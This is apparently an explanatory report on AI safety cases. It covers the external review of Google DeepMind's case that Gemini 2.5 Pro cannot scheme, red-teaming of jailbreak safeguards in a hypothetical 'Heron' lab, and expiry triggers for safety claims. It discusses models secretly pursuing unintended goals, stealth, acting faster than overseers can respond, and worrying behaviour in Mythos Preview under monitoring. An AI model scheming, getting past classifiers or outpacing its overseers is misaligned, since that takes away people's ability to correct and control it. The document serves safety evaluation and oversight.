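This criticism applies to much of the example by Clymer and colleagues, which takes a dangerous model as given and assesses whether the safeguards are strong enough. It applies less to their plans for after release, which include continuous testing and a deadline for repairs. For Heron, starting earlier would mean asking why the public version has the dangerous ability at all, which red-teaming can't answer. Training a separate public model without it might cost more and work less well, but any success would strengthen the jailbreak branch, the weakest part of the case.

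Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides worry that a company will decide on its conclusion and then write to support it. Collecting evidence without an argument doesn't prevent this either, since the company can still choose which results to emphasise.

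### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

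*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers had to write their own definition of "severe harm" because the safety case didn't contain one. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

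Some incidents have caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty software that sent out millions of orders within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same on purpose. But they undermine the premise that ordinary oversight is enough to stop anyone except the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, because one bad change that everybody accepts can be enough to cause it.

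The reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini was less stealthy than the best humans on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that this was true in real use. They also found that the stealth tests provided fewer independent pieces of evidence than there were tests.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind used this safety case to decide on a release. If it was only research, the reviewers held it to a stricter standard than the company intended. The reviewers praised the company for publishing it and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. Still, companies can avoid such criticism by publishing nothing, which gives them a reason not to publish.

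### Trying to prove the case wrong

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Its goal is that no credible doubt should remain that could change the conclusion. People who use it write down every step of the argument, search each one for defeaters, and weigh the evidence much as a likelihood ratio does. Barrett and colleagues found that last exercise helpful for thinking, but didn't find the outputs directly useful, because the probabilities were too subjective. (Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so their good opinion of the method isn't independent.)

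They also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the system is not safe enough. For Heron, an outside team might argue that criminals will bribe an engineer at one of the 57 untested organisations, who will work slowly enough to look like an ordinary customer. If the laboratory can't answer with evidence, it has to raise its risk figure. This is a good remedy for confirmation bias because the team succeeds by finding problems. The reviewers also recommend that outsiders form their own opinion of the risks before reading the company's.

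A search for defeaters can end with some still open. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops Google DeepMind's case further, relying more on controls around the model. One defeater it lists, rated high in severity and unresolved, is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond. Another is that nobody has derived the case's target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident anyone should be of meeting it. The Heron laboratory's 5% figure also needs a derivation and an assessment of confidence.

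Independently challenging a safety case takes time. The review took about four person-months of work, spread over half the time that Heron's claim lasts. Eight people working full time could in principle do the same amount of work in two weeks, but they would need the documents before release.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic tried a much faster check, giving Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asking it to review the draft of the August risk report. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic considered the criticism fair and published the report anyway. A model reviewing its own maker isn't independent, but it can compare a draft with far more records than a human could read in that time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body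 that helps oversee the company, could have demanded an outside review of the report but did not.

### Expiry dates and triggers

A safety case that was sound when written can later become wrong, even if nobody made a mistake. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made its model safe. They want every safety case to state what observation would invalidate it. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for one year of expected improvements in how people use the model, and for additional training with up to 10% of the original computing power. If either limit is exceeded, the developer must write a new case.

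Regular updates alone are too slow. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. It had closed the gap in its biology classifiers by the end of April but published the corrected rating only in August, so for over three months readers relied on a rating that was no longer reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives another reason to review a case early. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only during the monitored use that followed. The institute recommends releasing models in stages and renewing the authorisation repeatedly.

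When Heron's claim expires, approved organisations should lose access automatically unless somebody has approved a new case. If access continued by default, a busy company could keep an outdated case in force by not discussing it.

The laboratory also needs to decide before release how it will respond to each trigger. Suppose its staff miss the thirtieth staged breach after stopping the first 29. The results would then support a detection rate of only about 85%, so the risk from approved users would rise from 1% to 1.5%, which is the whole allowance for that branch. The laboratory could continue, but after one more miss it should suspend the affected access until it has improved its monitoring. If it waited until then to choose a rule, the people responsible for sales would have a strong reason to call the miss a special case.

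If the triggers are too sensitive, people will learn to ignore them. The laboratory may adjust its classifiers every week, and it can't hire ten new red teams each time. For small changes, it could replay a fixed set of old attacks and reopen the jailbreak branch only if one of them works better than before. But if criminals have a working exploit, the laboratory should close the route they used on the same day and keep it closed until outsiders have reviewed a new case.
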